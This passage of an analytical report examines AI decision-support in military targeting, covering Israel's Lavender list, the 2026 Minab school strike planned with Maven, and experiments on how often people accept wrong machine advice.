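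The documentary *NAZA* (2026), named after the military's shorthand for collateral damage, contains interviews with 24 insiders. One called 20 the "benchmark" for junior Hamas members. Abraham co-directed the film, so it does not independently confirm his earlier work. On Israeli television, the journalist Raviv Drucker doubted that Abraham could have verified such testimony. Abraham answered that editors at *The Guardian* had seen the raw material and that his team had verified the soldiers' identities and the cases they discussed, according to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026).

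The military argues that intelligence staff often saw only the early stages of planning and could mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. The film-makers reply that some of their sources took part in final approvals. Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel* quotes the military's spokesman, who called the allegations false on the basis of the promotional material and asked to see the whole film. The most serious allegation, that commanders approved a risk of 500 civilian deaths for one target, comes from a single participant, and the military denies ever planning or approving such a strike.

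Further evidence indicates that the estimates of who was at home were crude. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, summarises a *Washington Post* investigation in which soldiers described how staff assessed 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software counted active mobile phones and cleared the bombing if less than a quarter of the population seemed to remain. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. Human Rights Watch had concluded in 2024 that four of the Israeli military's digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations.

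Woodcock and Rehak cite a much larger figure, 850,000 targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and suggest that this could amount to half or more of Gaza's people and infrastructure. The figure comes from Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms supplier. It covers Lebanon as well as Gaza and seems to count detections of vehicles and other objects along with people, so it shouldn't replace the 37,000.

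*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests AI improved the IDF's speed more than its accuracy. It also concludes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

### Review time and errors

If an officer spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names, the checks would take about 206 hours. The table shows how long ten reviewers, each working ten hours a day, would have needed for longer checks.

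| Time per name | Total hours | Days for ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 31 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 370 |
| 8 hours | 296,000 | 2,960 |

The last row uses the time the American strike cell spent following one car in Kabul. The army could not have given every name that much attention within weeks, but it could have spent five minutes on each. It could also have kept a shorter list. The 20-second figure is B.'s estimate of his own routine and excludes the separate check on expected civilian deaths.

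If the 10 percent error rate from the sample held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. If the staff checked 300 names, for example, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The true number could lie outside that range, because the staff tested for affiliation with Hamas, a looser criterion than membership of its military wing, and because the threshold later moved.

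The limit on civilian deaths was a maximum, but Rehak treats it as a forecast and says that 100 junior targets implied at least 1,500 civilian deaths. If the air force had attacked all 37,000 people Lavender marked and killed 15 civilians each time, 555,000 civilians would have died. Gaza's health ministry counts more than 73,000 dead in the whole war, fighters included, and IDF officials estimate that two to three civilians were killed for every fighter. The air force must have attacked far fewer people than that, or usually killed far fewer civilians than the limit allowed, and probably both.

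### Who decided, if the officers are right

Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, does not count Lavender as one because a person decides separately whether to strike. These attacks were therefore formally human-in-the-loop. But an officer who approves every male name decides very little, and on this account three earlier choices largely determined who died.

The choice of training examples affected whom Lavender marked. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. Training on their records made the software more likely to mark other people with civilian jobs and similar habits, and a reviewer who approved a name in 20 seconds could not have noticed this.

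Setting the score threshold was another critical decision. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. Suppose that 20,000 people score above a high threshold and 5 percent of them, or 1,000, are errors. Officers then lower the threshold until the list has 37,000 names, of which 10 percent are errors. The 17,000 added names include 2,700 errors, or about 16 percent, so they are about three times as likely to be wrong as the original ones, and the people were added without having done anything new. Setting a threshold is therefore a targeting decision about thousands of people at once, even though whoever sets it may not see any of their names.

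The third choice was the limit on civilian deaths. B. said that it fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult when whole families were at home, and that the army later raised it again. A suspect at home with ten relatives could have been targeted in the first week but not in the second. But if the estimating software calculated that half the neighbourhood had fled, it would count only five relatives, and the attack would be within the lower limit too.

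Some of these decisions did not require high rank. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He later thought it had been a serious decision to make alone.

Staff sometimes had hours to intervene, whereas a Patriot crew may have under a minute to question a track. In one case, staff understood that the target was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. without anyone checking again that he was there. He had moved elsewhere with his family in the meantime, and two other families were in the building.

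### Whether this differs from older target lists

Defenders of the system can reply that officers have always approved targets that someone else found. A pilot who attacks a depot listed in the daily order does not repeat the analysts' week of work. Twenty seconds may be enough for a last check if other people have already examined the target thoroughly.

Some of Abraham's sources defended the practice. One said that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior fighter. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Amy Neustein, in an Israel National News opinion piece summarised by Lebanon24, adds that Israel was under pressure to free more than 240 hostages and finish the war quickly. She thinks relying only on human checks might have made attacks less precise, and notes that human analysts have biases too. GRIP (2025), a peace research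 group, suggests that the destruction might have been much the same without AI, though nobody can know.

The point about time is valid, as the table shows. B.'s argument is weaker, because people who had suffered the same losses chose the threshold and the limit on civilian deaths. The comparison with older lists holds only if somebody examined the evidence about each person before the name reached the approving officer. An analyst does this for a conventional list. The IDF says an analyst still did, in which case a 20-second approval could be reasonable. The officers say nobody did for junior suspects, which would make the voice check the only human examination of those people.

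The military's records could probably settle this. Computer logs might show how long each file was open, whether anyone looked at the underlying intelligence and how many names officers rejected. The rejection rate alone would not be enough. Suppose 100 names in a batch of 1,000 are wrong. An officer who rejects 100 at random will catch about ten errors, while a careful one who also rejects 100 might catch 80. To tell them apart, the army would have to add to the list names it knows to be wrong and count how many the officers catch, much as researchers do in experiments on machine advice.

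Checks after each strike would also help. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls to learn whom a bomb had killed. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time, and so often did not know whether the target had died or how many others had.

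## The Minab school strike of 2026: an old database entry and an AI targeting system

Lavender produced new names that Israeli officers acted on within weeks, but in the American case from Iran the information was years old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz, while children were in class. U.S. intelligence still classified the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility. The Guard Corps is the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The planners used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that had become central to American targeting.

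### What Maven combines and recommends

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software sort through drone footage from the Middle East and pick out possible militant hideouts. The American company Palantir has since turned it into a much broader product. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the product merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this.

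Staff can ask Maven for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by strategic importance. For a given target, it can suggest which unit is best placed to attack, from what direction and with what munition. After the attack, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Maven has included a large language model since late 2024. The first was Anthropic's Claude, which it used until a contract dispute led the Pentagon to bar the company.

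Even with Maven, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders are supposed to review a target before a launch crew receives it. According to The New Indian Express, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command (Centcom), said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. The strikes that Maven helps to plan are therefore formally human-in-the-loop.

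### From the wall to the missiles

The fullest account of how the school became a target comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It also appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Together with other reporting, it gives this sequence:

- 2013 to 2017. A wall goes up between the school and the rest of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Amnesty International dates it to between 2013 and 2016, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. Bloomberg's analysis has the walls and separate entrances finished by 2017.
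- 2018. A commercial satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, and play markings on the ground.
- 2019. An American intelligence analyst notices changes at the site and records them, but in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting. The database entry stays as it is.
- Late February 2026. Negotiations with Iran collapse, and the Trump administration demands an overwhelming first blow. Staff have days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The Guard's naval division is high on Centcom's list, and the school goes into Maven under its old classification. It comes out as a recommended target for the first day.
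- The last 24 to 48 hours. Reviewers normally look at each target once more before a strike. Nobody removes the school.
- 28 February. The Tomahawks hit the school in the morning. Other munitions hit at least five buildings in the Guard compound next door, according to satellite images that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes. Within hours, some Pentagon staff know that the United States is responsible.

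The attackers could have discovered the school from public sources. A Reuters investigation, republished by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found that the school had a colourful website and years of activity online. It also appeared in Iranian business listings.

The Free Press Journal cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But imagery that old in February 2026 would date from about 2019, some two years after the wall was finished and a year after the image with the football pitch. Either the officials used an older image, or the signs of a school were visible and nobody recognised them. A rule against old imagery would deal with the first problem, but only more careful examination of the images would deal with the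 second.

### Counting the dead

Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded. Its researchers went through dozens of sources to identify victims by name and match siblings with their parents. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) also reports an independent count of 157, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old.

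Minab's prosecutor puts the death toll at 156, but his list of 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician adds up to 155. Mehr, an Iranian news agency, reported a similar list cited by the Republican congressman Thomas Massie. That list also includes a teacher's unborn child, which probably explains the difference.

Other figures are higher. Livingstone reported at least 168 dead in March, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Klare gives more than 170. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) lists 168 students and 14 teachers killed, apparently because someone mistook a total death toll for the number of students. The counts of about 157 seem the most reliable, since at least one is based on the names of individual victims.

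### What the Pentagon's investigators found

By early March, a preliminary review had found that the United States was probably responsible. ARY News, summarising *The New York Times*, reported that Centcom had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. A fuller inquiry began the same month.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said the inquiry had found many smaller failures rather than a single disastrous decision. The first was the old classification, which nobody had corrected. The rush before the war made this more dangerous. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

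The investigators also found that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence about a target. The officials could not explain why they expected this.

The last failure involved the teams that specialize in civilian harm, which the Biden administration had expanded after the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. Their work includes mapping the civilians around a target and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials were not sure that one would have exposed the mistake.

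Bloomberg's account is detailed, but it depends on unnamed officials who were limited in what they could share. The Pentagon had not published the report when they spoke, although they said it had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force its release. On 20 October, Hegseth said the investigation was continuing and the Pentagon would publish the results when it was time, according to *伊朗小学遇袭事发近8个月 美国“仍在调查”* (惠, 2026), a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua. Mehr's later article on Massie's attempt to impeach Hegseth, partly over Minab, still described the American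 investigation as unfinished.

CNN's reporting, summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, suggests that the delay affected the military as well as public knowledge. Analysts almost always fully review the available intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered such a review for Minab. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Centcom also gave only a few officers access to the inquiry's interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

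### Whether people or software were to blame

Many critics blamed AI in the first days after the strike. Former military officials instead blamed the people who had spent years gathering intelligence, studying satellite photographs and compiling target lists, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A fixed military compound would have been on such a list long before the war. Current software, the officials said, mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

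Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel, and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Reviewers commonly ask for such a comparison when they notice something odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here. Software could therefore have helped, but the software that planners actually used may still have been at fault. At Minab, the comparison depended on a person first becoming suspicious, and the old record gave reviewers no reason to be.

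Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said that users' expectations of such tools often differ from the contract.

Palantir is probably right that Maven did not malfunction. The system received a record that listed the site as military and treated it as military. But after the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. According to a person familiar with the work, the function has already caught some anomalies. Some Centcom staff had wrongly assumed that such a check was already in place. It was technically possible, but nobody had made sure that it existed.

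The former officials' account and the later findings are mostly compatible. People created the error and left it in the database, and trust in Maven may then have made other people less likely to look for it. Albergotti concluded in March that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong". That now looks too strong, because six months later Bloomberg's sources named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. How much difference the over-reliance made is still unknown, since the same reviewers might have approved the same record on paper.

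### One target every 86 seconds

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The strike rate doesn't show how long anyone had to decide whether the building was a school, because the reviews happened earlier and many people can review different targets at the same time. Centcom had compiled its target lists over decades, with military lawyers examining them. For Minab, nobody has published an estimate of checking time like the Israeli officer's 20 seconds per name.

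If a proper check took 30 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would have taken 500 person-hours. Twenty-five reviewers working ten hours a day could have finished in two days. Centcom's one remaining civilian-harm specialist would have needed 50 days, and the former team of ten would have needed five. Spending five minutes on a recent satellite image of each site would have taken about 83 hours, or one long day for eight or nine people.

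Even a rushed headquarters would have had time for that. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse when the targets are pre-planned and the attacker chooses when to begin. The United States could have waited two days, or struck 900 targets and left the least certain hundred for later. Planners attacked so many places at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and delaying the strike on one building in a naval compound by a few days would hardly have hindered that.

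The pace later in the war may have been riskier for other sites. Klare cites a White House count that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Strikes were less frequent than on the first day, but planners had presumably used up much of the list they had prepared in peacetime. Staff would have had hours or days, not years, to complete the whole process for targets that Maven proposed during the fighting.

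### A February approval and a much older decision

People at Centcom approved the Minab strike in February 2026, believing the target was a naval facility. According to the inquiry's sources, confidence in that description stayed high from one stage to the next.

Several stages of review are useful if the reviewers can make different mistakes. If five reviewers check independently and each misses half of all wrong entries, all five will miss the same wrong entry about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If all five rely on the same record, the later reviewers add almost nothing, and the chance of a miss stays close to 50 percent. The lawyer and the commander may both do their jobs conscientiously and still approve a strike on a school, because they are both relying on a record that describes it as a barracks.

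The classification of the site as military therefore determined what the missiles hit. Someone made that classification years before the war, probably when it was still accurate. After the wall went up, nobody with power over the database reconsidered it. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 wrote a note, but it went where no targeting officer would see it. Singer and Wright wrote in 2013 about decisions moving away from the moment of attack. At Minab, the decision came so long before the attack that the building had since become a school.

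One objection to this reading is that leaving an entry alone is not a decision, whereas the people who planned the attack in February made several, including to set the pace they did and not to involve the civilian-harm specialists. More seriously, CNN's sources say that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If those warnings mentioned Minab, the commanders made the critical decision, and made it recently. If the warnings were only that many entries were old, the commanders accepted a general risk without knowing which targets it affected, and the old classification still determined which building was hit. The unpublished report could probably settle this.

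On 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The investigators found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes their conclusion that failing to update the databases and verify the target was more than negligence. In their view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

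That finding requires awareness of the risk. CNN's account of ignored warnings is evidence of such awareness, while Bloomberg's description of confident reviewers is evidence that the reviewers, at least, lacked it. Both accounts could be true of different people. The mission investigates and cannot convict anyone, though courts may use its findings.

The US government has not engaged with the details. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organisation's report and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. According to Shalev, the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. In March, President Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks of its own, though no American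 official has offered evidence of this. In May, Cooper acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but in July Trump said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

### The Chinese ship

In another incident from the same war, the false information was new and was produced partly with AI. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises a CNN report of 18 September that the U.S. military had been preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and CNN's sources called the resulting intelligence report "entirely false".

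Military planes were already in the air when the error in the report came to light, and one source believed that the incident had almost started a war between the United States and China. CNN did not explain who caught the mistake or how, or establish what the analyst had asked the AI to do. The software might have invented the cargo, mistranslated a document or accurately summarised a bad source.

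Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. It may well be, but nobody can be sure without knowing what the analyst saw and checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told him that bad intelligence officers had always passed on claims without questioning where the data came from. She thinks AI makes this worse because it increases their confidence and makes the origin of a claim harder to see.

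A commander who reads that a ship carries nuclear components has much the same problem as one who reads that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard, because neither can judge the claim without going back to the evidence behind it. Since the plan was to board the ship rather than hit it with a missile, sailors would eventually have looked in the hold, but only after American forces had seized a Chinese ship.

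## Experiments on whether people correct a machine's target advice

Both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control depend on people catching a machine's mistakes. Nobody outside the U.S. military knows what the analyst in the Chinese ship case checked. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and can put hundreds of people in the same situation, so they can count how often people catch a mistake.

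People who rely on a machine's advice can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, they act on wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did when its screen showed the Tornado as a missile. In an error of omission, they miss something because the machine did not flag it, which was the risk for the Centcom staff who expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence. Errors of commission are easier to study, because researchers only have to give people wrong advice and count how many follow it.

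### Random advice on whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 students and one with 423 American adults online. In each round, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings in about five seconds. Every photograph carried a symbol that marked the people there as enemies or civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and the round continued like this:

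1. The participant said whether the symbol had meant enemies or civilians, and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
2. A robot gave its opinion.
3. The participant answered again, with a new rating.
4. The participant fired a missile or withdrew.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then completed twelve rounds. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They did not know that it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

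| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed, the online adults did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Some participants interacted with a humanoid with a moving face, while others read its verdict in a text box, and those who read the text still changed their answers 65 percent of the time. The online adults rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although nobody had told them how either was doing.

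Participants had some reason to trust the robot. They could not look at the symbols again, their average confidence was only about 55, and the robot claimed to process images. The main clue that something was wrong was how often it disagreed with them. A perfect robot would have contradicted the students in about 28 percent of rounds, or three or four times out of twelve, and this one did so six times. Few people would notice that difference in so short a session.

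The task puts participants in a position like that of a commander who has to approve a target without seeing the evidence behind it, although Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend it to resemble real military procedures. Participants also kept some judgement of their own. They changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, and they were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

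### Who follows the advice

People may do better if they can check the machine's answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's aircraft from an adversary's by the shapes of the wings and tail. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

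After answering, most participants received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn found that how often people switched answers after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a measure combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the least background switched 20 percent of the time, those with a modest background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

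This measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the fall to 16 percent could mean better judgement or just more stubbornness. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the advice, which suggests better judgement. But only 25 of the 9,000 people got both quiz questions about AI fully right, so there is little evidence about real experts.

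Skill at the task mattered too. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got them all right.

In May 2025 the same researchers and a colleague at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of rounds and the survey group in 9.0 percent.

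Those figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Even these figures understate the errors that would matter in a real approval procedure, because they count only changes of answer. If a cadet had already mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy and the AI made the same mistake, the cadet's error was not counted, but the friendly aircraft would still have been shot down.

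Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public had answered three years before the cadets, who were also much better at recognising the aircraft during practice (77 percent correct against 52). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but selection, motivation or general military training could account for the remaining gap.

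They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and keeping an answer that the AI has just confirmed is not rejecting advice. If 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and got AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice, including those in which the AI agreed, which is close to the published total of 516.

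Evidence of distrust is better on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military dilemmas, found that participants often refused to credit a robot's moral advice even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." This evidence comes from the reasons people gave in writing, whereas Holbrook's figures record what people did. People probably also find it easier to doubt a machine's ethics than its identification of a target, and a targeting system mostly presents its output as fact, such as that an object is a launcher or a man is a militant.

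### Redirecting a missile in flight

Long before these studies, the U.S. Navy was planning a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect to a new target in mid-flight. One strike might involve up to 128 missiles. When an urgent target appeared, the operator would have to choose which missile to divert based on fuel, warhead, distance and the importance of the missile's original target.

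In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to use. The participants were 64 engineering students who had trained for an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student solved two problems on paper while a classmate timed them. Both problems came with a grid of missiles and targets, and one grid also had shaded circles ranking the computer's three best choices. For half of the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because of a piece of intelligence it could not take into account.

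The recommendations made students significantly faster but not more accurate overall. When the top recommendation was right, they generally chose correctly. When it was wrong, significantly more of them chose the wrong missile (p = 0.024; a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance). Some followed the computer despite having intelligence that contradicted it.

The experiment was small, with one decision per student in each condition, and a paper grid is very different from a control room. But it led Cummings and Guerlain to change the next prototype so that the computer found all the missiles that could reach the target but no longer recommended which one to use.

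In a later experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues expected people to rely more on automation under time pressure. Participants did use it significantly more often, but their approach to solving the problem did not change significantly. Their greater use of the software does not necessarily mean that they believed it more.

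### How many errors get through

The effect of a human check on wrong attacks comes down to one multiplication:

*share of recommendations that become wrong attacks = machine's error rate × chance that the person accepts an error*

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If the reviewer catches 40 percent of those errors, 60 wrong targets, or 6 percent of the list, get through. This calculation leaves out errors of omission, such as the software's failure to detect a child.

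None of the targeting experiments described so far included a veto. Cummings and Guerlain use a ten-step scale of automation on which approval is step five and a veto within a limited time is step six. In their experiment, as in Holbrook's and in Horowitz and Kahn's, the choice stayed open until the participant answered. The results therefore apply directly to in-the-loop control, but only by further inference to on-the-loop control.

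*Teammates Instead of Tools* studied people who identified targets together with a software agent. In one condition the agent suggested what an object was, and in another it reported that it had already marked the object. Participants distrusted the agent most in the first condition. If that holds more widely, people may question a machine's suggestion more readily than something it has already done. But person and agent had to work together in both conditions, so the conditions differed mainly in wording.

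A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of a short time limit on vetoes. A proper check takes 20 seconds and catches 80 percent of errors. The operator checks as many of 1,000 recommendations as time allows, never rejects a correct one, and lets the unchecked ones stand.

| Time per target | Share of errors caught | Wrong attacks with a veto | Wrong attacks with approval | Correct targets not attacked with approval |
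|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 80% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 s | 40% | 60 | 10 | 450 |
| 5 s | 20% | 80 | 5 | 675 |
| 2 s | 8% | 92 | 2 | 810 |

With enough time, the two arrangements give the same result. As time runs short, a veto lets through almost every error, while approval leaves the unchecked targets alone. (The second column gives the share caught under a veto.)

The last column shows why approval is hard to maintain. An air-defence crew that left 450 of 900 incoming missiles alone would not survive. Delay is less dangerous in a bombing campaign, but commanders may still want the list finished. Reviewers then speed up instead of leaving names unchecked, as described by the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name. If they glance at every name and catch only 8 percent of the errors, approval results in 92 wrong attacks, the same number as the two-second veto.

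### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Better software lowers the first number in the formula but may raise the second. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator reviews 100 a day, an error comes up about every ten days. An operator who approves everything without looking is right 99.9 percent of the time and may never hear about the errors. Each day without a known error makes checking feel more like a waste of effort.

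Even a careful operator's objections can be mostly wrong when the system rarely errs. Suppose she catches 80 percent of the system's errors but also objects to 2 percent of its correct recommendations. If 10 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, she catches 8 of them and raises about 200 false objections. Only about one objection in 26 is justified, so her commander will probably learn to overrule her. If the system were wrong 10 percent of the time, about four in five of her objections would be justified.

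A more accurate machine can still lead to fewer wrong attacks, even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and the share of errors caught falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. Wrong attacks then fall from 6 percent of recommendations to 0.9 percent, but the reviewer prevents only 1 wrong attack per 1,000 recommendations, down from 40. It would be reasonable to prefer the more accurate machine, but the reviewer would no longer be an important safeguard.

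Holbrook and colleagues argue that putting effort into the software works best for narrow tasks in which machines clearly outperform people. The error rate can also be hard to establish in war. If an army assumes that the people it killed were combatants unless someone proves otherwise, its records will understate the software's error rate.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer's judgement is independent of the machine's, but long use may erode that independence. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, which did not involve weapons, participants classified images with help from a biased AI and kept making the same kind of error after it was removed. A reviewer who has learned from the system what a militant's phone records look like may find its mistakes convincing.

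Boredom adds to these problems. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) discusses surveillance vessels that cross the ocean at a few knots while almost nothing happens. She suggests that their logs could condense the uneventful hours and highlight changes and ambiguities. That would probably help a tired watchkeeper, but the software would then determine what the watchkeeper sees, and any change it failed to recognise would be omitted along with the uneventful hours.

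### Evidence on remedies

Training is the most popular remedy. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they come from comparing two different groups, not from a trial in which only some cadets received training. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little AI background followed the advice more than people with almost none, so a half-day introduction to AI might make staff more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

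Another idea is to tell people how reliable the machine is, which can work, at least with people who are prepared to use the information. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested as when they had described it as still in testing. The description made hardly any difference to comparable members of the public. However, the researchers described the adviser only in general terms and did not give a probability for each target. A general warning had little effect on Holbrook's participants, whose robot had told them at the start that it was fallible.

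Probabilities for individual targets are also limited, because they can reflect only the uncertainty that the software can calculate. The shaded circles on the Tomahawk grid showed how well each missile suited the target, but they could not reflect the intelligence that made the top choice wrong, because the computer did not have it.

Designers can also ask for the human's judgement before showing the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues did this, as did Horowitz and Kahn, and many people still changed correct answers. Neither team had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so their results cannot show how much the order helps. Asking first would still let an army store both answers and see how often its reviewers gave way to the machine and, later, whether they had been right to.

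Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which design features that made people think harder reduced overtrust. For life-and-death decisions, Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a pause before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Both would slow the decision. Cummings and Guerlain's solution, showing the options without recommending one, also loses the speed that made the recommendation attractive.

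Devitt argues that training can speed up quick, practised reactions to some extent, but that nobody can speed up careful deliberation. She therefore proposes that commanders deliberate beforehand. They would watch a fast weapon slowed down in simulation, work through its choices one by one, and then set out what it may do in an "advance control directive". Her model is the document in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. She offers no experiment to support the proposal. It would give commanders time to think, as the people who wrote the Patriot criteria had, but it would also move the critical decision to a point before anyone had seen the actual target.

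### Whether trained crews would do better

Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers, who may not behave as soldiers would. They have no experience with the equipment and no training in its weaknesses, and they face no consequences for being wrong. The cadets' results support this objection to some extent, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians.

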